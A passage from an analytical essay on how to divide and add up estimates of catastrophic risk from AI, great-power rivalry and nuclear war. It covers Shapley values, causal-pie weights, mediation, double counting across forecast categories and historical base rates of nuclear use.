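**Sequential removal.** Another approach is to imagine removing the causes one at a time and to credit each with the resulting fall in risk. Removing AI first lowers the chance of war from 20% to 8%, so AI is credited with 12 percentage points. Removing rivalry then lowers the chance to 2%. If rivalry is removed first, the chance falls to 4%, and removing AI then lowers it by only 2 points. Ferguson and colleagues show that these sequential shares add up to the joint share whatever the order, though each cause's share depends on the order.

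Eide and Gefeller, the statisticians who introduced sequential shares in 1995, suggested starting with the largest cause. Mason and Tu (2008) describe Eide and Gefeller's example of chronic cough in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*. Smoking alone had a share of 41.2%, and smoking and workplace dust together had 51.2%, so smoking got 41.2% and dust got the remaining 10%. This rule gives a definite answer, but it assigns the entire joint part to the cause that already looks biggest.

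**Causal-pie weights.** Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, leave the joint part whole and report it as a separate item. With R for the rate of an outcome, and both causes present throughout the population, the interaction's weight is:

(R with both − R with only the first − R with only the second + R with neither) / R with both

If we treat the probabilities in the example as approximate rates, the interaction accounts for (20 − 4 − 8 + 2)/20, or 50%, of the risk, AI alone for 10%, rivalry alone for 30% and the background for 10%. Lee and Wu prefer actual rates, which don't depend on the length of the period. When we convert the century-long probabilities into constant rates, the interaction accounts for 53%, AI alone for 9%, rivalry alone for 28% and the background for 9%.

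They applied the method to deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. Smoking alone accounted for 19.7% of the deaths, chewing the stimulant betel quid alone for 18.5%, and the interaction between the two for 27.1%. Eliminating betel quid would therefore prevent 45.6% of the deaths, because it would prevent those that needed both habits as well as those due to betel quid alone. They also reworked estimates for oesophageal cancer, where the shares for five risk factors added up to 115.8% and left no room for any other cause. In their version, the five factors acting separately account for 41.9% of deaths, combinations of them for about a third, and everything else for 25.4%.

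Causal-pie weights are the most informative of these rules, because they show what removing either cause or both would achieve. But they require that no cause ever prevents the outcome and that two pies never complete at the same moment. For the state with two warning systems, the formula would assign 18 points to each system and −18 to their interaction, but a negative share of wars is impossible. Lee and Wu also leave open how to divide the interaction between the causes, so the method doesn't give a single figure for AI.

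**Shapley values.** The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide what a group achieves together among its members. Each cause gets its average added effect over all the orders in which the causes could enter:

| Order of entry | Added by AI | Added by rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then rivalry | 2 (from 2% to 4%) | 16 (from 4% to 20%) |
| Rivalry, then AI | 12 (from 8% to 20%) | 6 (from 2% to 8%) |
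| Average | 7 | 11 |

AI gets 7 points (35% of the risk), rivalry gets 11 (55%), and the background keeps 2 (10%). *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) explains a shortcut for two causes, in which each party keeps what it could achieve alone plus half of the surplus from combining. For AI, that is 2 + ½ × (18 − 2 − 6), or 7.

For two causes, the Shapley value gives the same result as an equal split. With more causes, it divides each joint part equally among the causes involved, which is equivalent to calculating causal-pie weights and then splitting each interaction evenly. Epidemiologists call this the average attributable fraction, and Erren and Morfeld recommend it for problems of shared responsibility. Ten causes can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, so Ferguson and colleagues used a random sample of 10,000 orders when they divided the risk of stroke among ten factors.

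### When AI acts through rivalry

All of these calculations hold rivalry fixed, but AI may be one reason why the powers are rivals. Rivalry is then a mediator, a step through which AI acts. Suppose AI raises the chance of intense rivalry from 50% to 70%. The chance of war becomes:

without AI: (0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 8%) = 5%

with AI: (0.3 × 4%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 15.2%

AI adds 10.2 points, which is 67% of the risk. How many of those points we attribute to AI's effect on rivalry depends on which of AI's effects we introduce first.

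| Order of the steps | Direct effect of AI | Effect through rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect first | 7 points (from 5% to 12%) | 3.2 points (from 12% to 15.2%) |
| Extra rivalry first | 9 points (from 6.2% to 15.2%) | 1.2 points (from 5% to 6.2%) |

The extra rivalry does more harm when AI is already present, because intense rivalry then adds 16 points to the chance of war instead of 6. If diplomats stopped AI from worsening relations but armies kept using it, the risk would fall by 3.2 points. If armies gave up every dangerous use of AI but AI still worsened relations, the risk would be 1.2 points higher than in a world without AI.

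The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a four-way decomposition for such cases. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* recommends it because studying mediation and interaction separately gives inaccurate results when one variable does both. With the formulas in *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*, AI's 10.2 points divide as follows:

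| Part of AI's effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| AI without rivalry | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| AI combined with rivalry that would exist anyway | 10 × 0.5 | 5 |
| AI combined with rivalry that AI creates | 10 × 0.2 | 2 |
| Rivalry that AI creates, acting alone | 6 × 0.2 | 1.2 |

The 3.2 figure is the sum of the last two rows, which *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* calls the natural indirect effect. The 1.2 figure leaves out the 2 points that need both AI and the rivalry it creates. A forecaster who reports all four parts need not choose between the two figures.

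Dividing the whole 15.2% between AI and rivalry is harder, because some of the rivalry is an effect of AI. Mason and Tu argue that the division should follow the causal chain. In their example, smoking in pregnancy makes low birth weight more common, and both raise the rate of mild intellectual disability. They credit smoking with its whole effect, including the cases it causes through low birth weight. Then they adjust the number of underweight babies to what it would have been if smoking had no effect on weight, and calculate the share due to low birth weight from the adjusted figures. In an invented data set where the earlier factor makes the later one 1.2 times as common, the shares are about 27% and 18%. If the factors also interact, Mason and Tu report the interaction separately.

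Skipping this step can give misleading results. In another invented data set, babies born at high altitude weigh less on average but are no more likely to die. Adjusting for birth weight makes altitude look protective, whereas following the causal chain correctly gives altitude a share of zero. Similarly, someone who compared only equally hostile pairs of states could misjudge AI's effect on war, because AI may change how hostile states are to each other.

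Following the causal chain from AI to rivalry means removing AI first, along with the rivalry it caused. The risk falls by 10.2 points to 5%, and removing the remaining rivalry lowers it by another 3 points to the background level of 2%. If rivalry is removed first, the risk falls by 11.2 points, and removing AI then lowers it by only 2 more, because AI can no longer act through rivalry. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 6.1 points for AI and 7.1 for rivalry, or 40% and 47% of the risk.

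Mason and Tu object to such averages, partly because they usually assume that one risk factor can disappear while the others stay unchanged. Ferguson and colleagues avoid this problem by recalculating the later factors each time they remove an earlier one. In their study of stroke, the average share attributed to physical inactivity rose from 16.5% to 19.5% when they included its effects on factors such as blood pressure, while the ten factors together still accounted for 88.6% of cases.

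A clear direction of causation is still a reason to prefer Mason and Tu's order. But they acknowledge that their results depend on the order and that the method can't prove it right. Rivalry also drives states to race for AI, so a critic could put rivalry first and give it most of the risk.

### The case for Shapley values

Sempere's main complaint about simple with-and-without comparisons, which he calls counterfactual impact, is that they can lead people to cooperate badly. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. Together they could fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of benefit, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. The joint project needs both donations, so each donor can claim all 15 units and prefers the joint project. The world then gets 15 units instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate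 one, so donors who compared Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

The Shapley value also handles redundant causes. Sempere imagines ten people who each reproduce GPT-2, an early language model, and release it to the public. The first release does all the harm. Under a simple comparison, nobody is to blame, since the other nine would have done it anyway, whereas the Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the harm. For the two warning systems, it gives each 9 points instead of zero.

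There is a mathematical argument too. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- The parts add up to the whole.
- Causes that make the same difference in every combination get equal amounts.
- A cause that never makes any difference gets nothing.
- If we combine two separate problems, each cause gets the sum of what it would get in the two.

This is a strong argument for using Shapley values if we have to divide the joint part, since every other rule lacks at least one of these properties. But neither this argument nor the story of Alice and Bob shows that we have to divide it. If Alice and Bob made a single decision about their $2,000, an ordinary comparison of the results would also lead them to the separate projects.

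### Objections to Shapley values

The result depends on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose intense rivalry requires both a territorial dispute and deep distrust, and we list these as two causes. The probabilities stay the same, but the 10 joint points now depend on three causes, so AI gets a third of them instead of half. Its total falls from 7 points to 5.3, or 27% of the risk. If we instead keep rivalry whole and divide AI into three necessary parts, such as sensors, software and computing power, those parts together get 9.5 points and rivalry gets 8.5. AI now gets more than rivalry only because we described it in more detail. AI's attributable share is 60% in both cases, since removing AI still prevents the same wars.

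Sempere found the same problem with charities. In an invented case, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a small charity raises the figure to 35% by sending reminders. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. In his follow-up, he points out that no rule with the Shapley value's defining properties can avoid this, and that participants therefore have an incentive to split up.

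Someone also has to decide what counts as a cause rather than as background. Every nuclear war needs nuclear weapons, but the example treats them as given. If we add them to the list, all 20 points require them:

| | Weapons as background | Weapons as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 35% | 22% |
| Rivalry | 55% | 32% |
| Nuclear weapons | – | 47% |
| Background | 10% | – |

Counting something that was there all along cuts AI's share by more than a third. We could also count the island, the invention of radar or the laws of physics. Sempere wishes for a rule that wouldn't need to distinguish between Newton and the apple that supposedly fell on him, but fears that it would make "Nature" responsible for billions of deaths. The usual answer is to count only things that people could have chosen differently, but that still includes nuclear weapons, which people chose to build and governments could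 choose to dismantle.

The rule also leaves out how much each person contributed or intended. Sempere describes a man who hears of a worthwhile project and calls a woman, who supplies all the money and labour. If the project depended on his call, he gets as much credit as she does. In the island war, a careless officer who placed the radar station within easy reach of drones could get as much blame as the government that began the AI race. This equal division may be acceptable for describing causes, but it is a poor basis for assigning blame.

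Côté and Steuwer accept that the Shapley value is correct in principle for joint efforts like lifting the rock, but think it needs far more information than anyone usually has. Two causes require four probabilities, three require eight and ten require 1,024. Most of these probabilities are for worlds nobody has observed, such as one with advanced AI and nuclear weapons but no rivalry between great powers.

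The most serious objection for policy is that a Shapley value doesn't measure what any action would achieve. AI's Shapley value here is 7 points, but a treaty that removed AI would lower the chance of war by 12 points if rivalry continued and by 2 if rivalry had already ended.

Ord made a similar objection to the story of Alice and Bob, in a comment that Sempere quotes. If Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project, Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or go elsewhere and produce 10. A simple use of Shapley values would credit her with only 7.5 units for completing the project, so she would go elsewhere and the world would be worse off. Ord suggests treating commitments already made as part of the environment and dividing credit only among decisions that are still open. If only Alice's decision is open, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact, and she completes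 the project.

Sempere replies that this would reward people for committing first. A donor could promise money to a favourite charity and leave others little choice but to complete the project. Governments could do the same by declaring an arms programme irreversible, so that only their rivals seemed to have a choice left. This is a real danger when governments bargain with each other, but it doesn't make the 7-point Shapley value a good forecast. For a government that can't influence the rivalry, the expected benefit of removing AI depends on how likely the rivalry is to last. If that chance is three in four, risk is expected to fall by 9.5 points. The expected fall equals the Shapley value only if the chance is one in two.

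## How one nuclear war gets counted twice

The rules for dividing a risk among its causes all start from a known total. People often get that total by adding up separate estimates for AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. This can count a nuclear war twice if AI helped to start it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this century, judged by the but-for test, and a 6% chance that nuclear weapons inflict one. The two figures overlap, because they both include a 2% chance that AI causes a nuclear catastrophe. Out of 100 possible centuries:

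| | Nuclear catastrophe | No nuclear catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI causes no catastrophe | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Only 9 of the 100 centuries contain a catastrophe of either kind (2 + 3 + 4). Adding 5 and 6 gives 11, because it counts two centuries twice. With A for a catastrophe that AI causes and N for a nuclear one, the correct formula is:

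P(A or N) = P(A) + P(N) − P(A and N) = 5% + 6% − 2% = 9%

The overlap is part of both categories, so it can't be larger than the smaller one. Adding the two estimates therefore overstates the total by at most 5 points. The true figure is between 6%, if every AI catastrophe is also a nuclear one, and 11%, if none is. For any two estimates, the sum is at most twice the true total.

With more headings, the sum can be further off. If the forecaster also lists great-power war at 4%, the island war belongs under all three. Suppose the overlaps are 2% for AI and nuclear weapons, 1.5% for AI and great-power war, 3% for nuclear weapons and great-power war, and 1% for all three at once. Subtracting the three pairs removes the 1% entirely, so we have to add it back: 5 + 6 + 4 − 2 − 1.5 − 3 + 1 = 9.5. Adding great-power war raises the simple sum from 11% to 15%, but the true total only from 9% to 9.5%.

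The overlap is the chance of a nuclear catastrophe multiplied by the chance that AI caused it, given that it happened. This forecaster puts the first at 6% and would put the second at one in three, which gives 2%. Multiplying 5% by 6% gives only 0.3%, because it treats the two disasters as unrelated, when an AI-caused nuclear war is one event that fits both descriptions.

That fraction can be larger than AI's attributable share of nuclear risk, which subtracts the wars that AI prevents. In the earlier example with 200 wars in 1,000 centuries, AI was necessary for 150 of them, so the overlap was 15 percentage points. AI's attributable share was 60% of the 20% risk, or 12 percentage points.

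### A small risk beside a large one

Double counting can matter a lot for one category even when it barely changes the total. Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance from nuclear war. The combined risk is between 10% and 10.1%, however much the two overlap. But anywhere from none to all of the nuclear risk could also be counted under AI, so these two estimates alone don't show how much nuclear risk would remain if AI were safe.

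The entries in Ord's table add up to about 19%, but he puts the total at one in six, or 16.7%. If the entries were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 17.8%. The remaining gap means little, because Ord says in his caption, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, that each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

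*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats AI's risk as one part of a sum. It attributes to AI about 10 of the 16.7 percentage points in Ord's estimate. In March 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and the paper attributes about 3 of those points to AI. This is correct only if every possible catastrophe is counted under exactly one heading. The paper also describes Ord's total as a probability of extinction, though his definition includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia.

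### How the 2022 tournament defined a cause

The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament wrote unusually careful rules. They asked for the probability that incidents involving nuclear weapons would be "the cause of death" of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Nuclear weapons could count as "the cause" alongside other causes, provided the deaths would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the weapons' substantial involvement in the preceding year. Deaths in a nuclear winter counted too. As a guide, the organisers suggested imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If the deaths would have been almost as likely anyway, the weapons were not a proximate cause.

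An island war that killed enough people would clearly meet this definition, whatever the reason for the launch. For extinction from AI, the organisers asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Under a but-for reading of "cause", a nuclear war caused by AI would count there too if it killed enough people.

The forecasters did think about such wars when they considered AI. One team argued in its notes on AI catastrophes that armed forces adopt technologies they don't understand, so the chance of AI leading to nuclear war was rising. Another team imagined a military cyberweapon that teaches itself to avoid detection and starts a nuclear war on a public holiday. A more sceptical team thought AI might make nuclear first strikes more feasible, less feasible or neither. The Forecasting Research Institute also lists the effect of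 transformative AI among the forecasters' sources of uncertainty on the nuclear questions. The same wars could therefore have influenced both the AI and the nuclear forecasts, though the published medians don't show by how much.

The test for nuclear weapons would be harder to apply to AI. A one-year window hardly matters for a weapon that kills quickly, but it would exclude an AI race that had damaged relations ten years before a war. Imagining an unexpected failure also works less well, because if the larger power's tracking software had secretly stopped working before the island war, the smaller power's leader would have feared it just as much.

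*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), another project by the tournament's organisers, used similar language. It defined AI extinction as a fall in population below 5,000 with AI as "a proximate cause", so nuclear weapons could be another. The researchers asked 24 people, 21 of them experts, which events would significantly change their estimate of this risk. One expert named countries bringing AI into their nuclear launch decisions. That expert's estimate of AI risk probably included some nuclear wars, although bringing AI into launch decisions could also be a sign that governments were being reckless with AI in general.

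These were the tournament's median forecasts for 2100:

| Source of the risk | Catastrophe (superforecasters) | Extinction (superforecasters) | Extinction (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Nuclear experts also gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and experts of all kinds gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Based on the superforecasters' figures, the chance of a catastrophe from AI or nuclear weapons is between 4% and 6.13%, depending on how much the two risks overlap. If they overlap as much as possible, AI would cause just over half of the nuclear catastrophes. For extinction, the overlap could include the entire nuclear risk.

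In every column, the total is larger than the nuclear and AI figures combined. This doesn't rule out double counting, because the total also includes pandemics and other causes. But the gap is surprisingly wide for extinction. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens only 0.01%, so nuclear war, AI and engineered pathogens add up to 0.46%, less than half of the 1% total. The superforecasters may have attributed much of the risk to causes that nobody had named, or left some catastrophes out of every category.

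Part of the gap may also come from using medians, because the median of the totals doesn't generally equal the sum of the medians. Suppose three forecasters see no overlap between nuclear and AI catastrophe. They give nuclear catastrophe 1%, 4% and 9%, and AI catastrophe 2%, 1% and 9%, so their totals are 3%, 5% and 18%. The median forecasts are 4% for nuclear and 2% for AI, but the median total is 5%, not 6%. A reader might mistake the missing percentage point for overlap. With other numbers, the median total could be higher than the sum of the medians.

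The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for one danger tended to give higher estimates for the others. This limits the distortion from adding medians, since the medians would add up exactly if ranking people by their estimates gave the same order for both risks. This pattern doesn't help with the experts' column, because the nuclear figure there comes from nuclear experts, the AI figure from AI experts and the total from all the experts together.

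### Other boundaries in use

Metaculus defines the AI category more narrowly. In its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters assume that a global catastrophe has occurred and estimate the chance that it was "due to" a particular cause. In late 2025 they gave nuclear war 22%. Earlier that year, forecasters gave "an artificial intelligence failure-mode" 30%, though individual estimates varied widely. In the island war, the tracking software works as its makers intended, so it is hard to call the war an AI failure. A war that began with an AI system's false alarm would fit both the nuclear war and AI failure categories.

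Such percentages look like separate shares of a total, and *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* reads them that way, with AI taking nearly half and nuclear war and biological risks most of the rest. If the shares overlap, more is left for other causes than the percentages suggest. The same essay adds 9.1% and 16.9% to get a 26% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe. It can add them because one covers catastrophes in which people lose control of the AI and the other covers those in which they don't, so no catastrophe is counted in both. An AGI-related nuclear war might still be counted again in someone's estimate of nuclear risk.

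A survey on existential risk from AI used a much wider definition, which included any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this covers a nuclear war in 2050 in which AI played no part, if building a well-designed AGI by then would have prevented it. Almost all nuclear risk could then count as AI risk too.

Estimates also have to cover outcomes of the same severity before anyone can combine them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people count only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Adding an extinction-only p(doom) to the chance that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity would mix different outcomes, even if the two estimates had no events in common.

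The risks on a single list of AI risks can overlap too. The 2026 expert survey that warned against combining its probabilities covered 24 AI risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that weapons development appeared under both the dangerous capabilities of AI systems and the use of AI for attacks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These add up to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, but with heavy overlap it could be far lower.

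Some people split an event between headings instead of counting it under both. The market *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, on the prediction website Manifold, lets people bet on whether the next great disaster will be nuclear, AI, a pandemic or climate. If AI sets off one of the other disasters, the market pays out equally on AI and on whatever did the most harm to people. An AI-caused nuclear war would count half as AI and half as nuclear. War isn't on the list, so a conventional war that AI set off would count entirely as AI, even if AI had contributed no more to it than to the nuclear war.

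The split makes the market's prices add up to 100% but makes them hard to interpret. In the example with nine catastrophes, AI would get 4 of the 9 (its own 3 plus half of the 2 they share) and nuclear weapons would get 5, for prices of about 44% and 56%. But AI causes 5 of the 9 catastrophes, or 56%, and nuclear weapons inflict 6, or 67%, so both prices are too low to serve as probabilities. The actual prices, 13% for AI and 3% for nuclear, may be too low for another reason. One trader remarked that people who bet on a nuclear or AI disaster might not survive it to collect their winnings.

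### When each field leaves the war to the other

Both estimates can also omit AI-caused nuclear war. Researchers who study AI may consider it a nuclear problem, while nuclear forecasters may base their numbers on a history in which AI played no part. In the first example, the AI estimate would then be 3% and the nuclear estimate 4%, for a total of 7% instead of 9%.

Whether a sum is too high, too low or correct depends on how the two fields' rules fit together:

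| | Nuclear estimate includes AI-caused wars (6%) | Nuclear estimate leaves them out (4%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI estimate includes nuclear wars (5%) | 11% | 9% |
| AI estimate leaves them out (3%) | 9% | 7% |

Each rule is reasonable by itself, and someone who sees only the two estimates can't tell which rules produced them. Omission is harder to correct than double counting, because published estimates limit how much could have been counted twice but not how much both fields left out.

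Ord's table may have this problem. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five dangers that his 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" could cover:

- AI that doesn't try to do what its operators want
- AI that tries but makes catastrophic mistakes
- AI that obeys operators whose aims are bad for everyone else
- AI that pursues what humanity thinks it values instead of what it truly values
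- AI that does its job but has dangerous side effects, such as destabilising nuclear strategy

The essay considers three interpretations of Ord's 1 in 10. It might cover all five dangers, only some of them with the others negligible, or only some with the others substantial but missing from the table. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control of the future. He also mentions builders who want to win wars, deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines, but doesn't make clear whether his estimate includes them.

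In an online discussion, Ord said that his estimates for other dangers, such as nuclear war, included both direct extinction and the collapse of civilisation. He thought collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction but that humanity would recover from it nine times out of ten, so the two contributed about equally. He had not included these dangers' roles as risk factors, such as how coming close to a nuclear war that never happens affects total risk.

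If Ord treated AI the same way, his 1 in 10 estimate for AI leaves out the nuclear wars that AI makes more likely, as in the third interpretation. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war would include them only if he had AI in mind when he made it.

Nuclear forecasters' methods make such omissions likely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters in the 2022 tournament most often started from the fact that no nuclear catastrophe had ever happened. Some counted the near misses of the Cold War and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. Both methods rely on a period with little or no military AI, so a forecaster who extends them to 2100 without adjustment will leave out most of the risk that AI might add.

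### Shared causes inside one model

Researchers can also count the same danger twice within a single study. Kempkey and colleagues trace how smaller wars could lead to great-power war, catastrophic terrorism and the loss of control over AI. Five conditions recur along these routes: poor information, less time to decide, great powers that feel threatened, the spread of AI capabilities and the erosion of norms. Kempkey and colleagues analyse each route separately, and they acknowledge that this may count routes with a common driver, notably the spread of AI capabilities, more than once.

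In an invented example, two routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance. If they were unrelated, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.75%, close to the simple sum of 10%. Now suppose that both depend on dangerous AI capabilities spreading widely, which has a 10% chance. If the capabilities spread, each route independently has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and if they don't, neither route can. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 10% × 75%, or 7.5%. The routes overlap because both require the capabilities to spread, even though neither route causes the other.

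Great-power war is another driver of both AI risk and nuclear risk. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described a later project on AI risk. The participants most worried about AI said their estimates would change greatly depending on whether major powers declared war by 2030 and fought for at least a year. Karger thought they might expect such a war to speed up investment in AI. A great-power war would also make nuclear war more likely, so the extra AI risk and the extra nuclear risk would occur largely in the same futures.

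A model that multiplies its factors can double count in a different way, by letting one fact raise two factors. In the earlier example based on Kempkey and colleagues' first model, AI raised the escalation rate from 10% to 12% and the failure rate of de-escalation from 10% to 15%, and the expected number of great-power wars per decade came to 0.0225. Suppose both increases come from leaders having less time to talk, and the higher failure rate already captures the full effect of that lost time. The escalation rate should then have stayed at 10%, and the expected number of wars should be about 0.019, so counting the lost time twice makes the result a fifth too high.

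Treating causes separately can also make the total too low. If bad information makes short decision times more dangerous, the two together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. Kempkey and colleagues mention this too, but don't try to work out which error is larger. That is sensible for a paper that doesn't estimate an overall probability, but anyone who puts numbers into its models will have to account for both errors.

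When a driver is known, the solution is to estimate the risk with and without it, then average the two estimates, weighted by how likely each case is. In the example with two routes, AI capabilities have a 10% chance of spreading. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they spread and zero if they don't, so the weighted average is the correct 7.5%.

### How to avoid counting a war twice

Researchers can keep separate tallies by cause and by means without adding them together, as health researchers do for smoking and the diseases it causes. In the first example, the tally by means has 6 points for nuclear weapons and 3 for everything else, and the tally by cause has 5 for AI and 4 for everything else, so each adds up to 9. A tally by cause can still exceed the total if it lists several causes that work together, such as AI and rivalry.

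Another option is to count each event in only one category. If AI-caused nuclear wars count as nuclear, the estimates are 3% for AI and 6% for nuclear weapons. If they count as AI, the estimates are 5% and 4%. The total is 9% either way, provided everyone uses the same rule. But the choice determines which danger looks bigger, so a list of this kind should include its rule next to the numbers.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines a set of bad outcomes from AI so that no two could both apply. For example, it separates extinction through human misuse of AI from extinction that AI causes deliberately or by accident. Forecasters could therefore be asked about the whole set at once. People worried about AI gave a 40% chance that one of the outcomes would happen within a thousand years, and sceptics gave 30%. But the sceptics' median forecasts for three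 successive parts of that period were 7.6%, 12% and 20%, which add up to nearly 40%. Careful wording prevents double counting, but the medians for the parts still need not add up to the median for the whole. It also doesn't separate AI risk from nuclear risk, since AI could cause extinction through a nuclear war.

A survey can avoid this addition by asking for the total directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute's did in 2026. Subtracting the AI estimate from the total gives the risk from catastrophes that don't count as AI catastrophes, without counting any twice, but it doesn't show how many of the AI catastrophes would be nuclear wars.

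The most useful remedy is to report the joint cell of the table, which here is the 2% chance that AI causes a nuclear catastrophe. Readers can use that number and the two category totals to calculate the combined risk and convert between the rules for assigning a catastrophe to a category. Forecasters find very small probabilities hard to judge, so they may find it easier to estimate what fraction of nuclear catastrophes AI would cause. Multiplying that fraction by their estimate of nuclear risk gives the joint probability. They could also estimate what fraction of AI catastrophes would be nuclear and multiply it by their estimate of AI risk. In the example, the fractions are a third and two fifths, and both give 2%. If someone's two answers give different joint probabilities, they are probably using a different definition of an AI-caused war in each.

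## What evidence can supply the numbers

Surveys give rough estimates of the chance of nuclear war in the actual world. Nobody can observe a world without further AI progress, so estimates of the risk in that world have to rely on history, judgement or experiments.

A current forecast of nuclear war already includes the expected effect of AI, so dividing it by the factor by which AI raises the risk gives the risk without further AI progress. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. If AI doubles the risk, the chance without further progress is 2.5%, and AI's share of the risk is 50%. A common mistake is to multiply the forecast instead, which applies the doubling twice. Comparing the resulting 10% with 2.5% would give AI a share of 75%.

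Dividing gives the right answer only if the forecasters fully accounted for AI, which is doubtful. Many who gave high probabilities mentioned new military technologies, while those who gave low ones often pointed out that nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. Suppose the experts' 5% allowed for a 25% increase from AI when the true effect is a doubling. The chance without further AI progress would then be 4%, and the actual chance would be 8%.

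### The record since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years, and modern AI played little part in nearly all of those years, so the record seems a natural source for the baseline. The table shows how likely 80 years without nuclear use would have been at different constant yearly rates.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 80 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next century |
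|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out only rates above about 3.7% a year. It is weak evidence for choosing between 0.1% and 1%, although these imply very different risks over a century. Statisticians can still produce a single estimate by adding imaginary years to the record. Laplace's rule adds one year with nuclear use and one without, which gives 1 in 82, or 1.2% a year. Adding half a year of each instead, another common choice, halves the estimate to 0.6% with the same data.

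The only war in which a state used nuclear weapons adds little evidence. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) points out that Japan did not know the weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have made it surrender. The paper counts only a handful of later crises in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. If there were five such crises and each had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in nuclear use, the average risk was about 0.6% a year. At 1 in 100 it was 0.06%, and at 1 in 3 about 2%. The estimate therefore depends on the chance assigned to each crisis, which is also unknown, though historians can debate the Cuban missile crisis in detail.

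*AI Arms and Influence*, the King's College London study of simulated crises, suggests that the long absence of nuclear use may reflect "survivorship bias", because we can observe only crises that ended without it. This objection is strong for wars that would have left nobody to study them. But most nuclear wars would leave survivors who knew about them, and for those wars the small number of crises is a bigger problem than the bias.

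Even an exact historical rate would need adjusting before it could serve as the baseline, because a world in which AI stopped improving today would still have China's growing arsenal and the distrust that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Forecasts from before the AI boom

Old forecasts may avoid this problem, because the people who made them can hardly have allowed for today's AI. Williams and colleagues collected several. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or 0.68% a year. A group of 23 people without special training gave nearly the same figure, 30%. In 2005, a survey of 79 security specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, or 2.2% a year. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, which they thought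 similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

The experts' 2024 estimate of 5% by 2045 comes to about 0.25% a year, almost 90% below the 2005 figure. The two differ because the surveys asked different people about different events. In the 2005 survey, a single bomb in one city could count as a nuclear attack, whereas Williams and colleagues required 10 million deaths. The gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of AI or of anything else that happened in between.

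Forecasts of the same event also vary enormously. In the 2024 survey, the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. Kwong and colleagues cite eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. Most of the evidence that some people forecast unusually well comes from questions about the next one to six months, so a good record is limited evidence that someone can forecast accurately as far ahead as 2045.

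Forecasts differ so much between groups that comparing them can't reveal an AI multiplier of 1.5. To detect it, the same person would have to forecast the same event twice, with and without further AI progress, so that errors common to both answers would mostly cancel.

### Forecasts about AI itself

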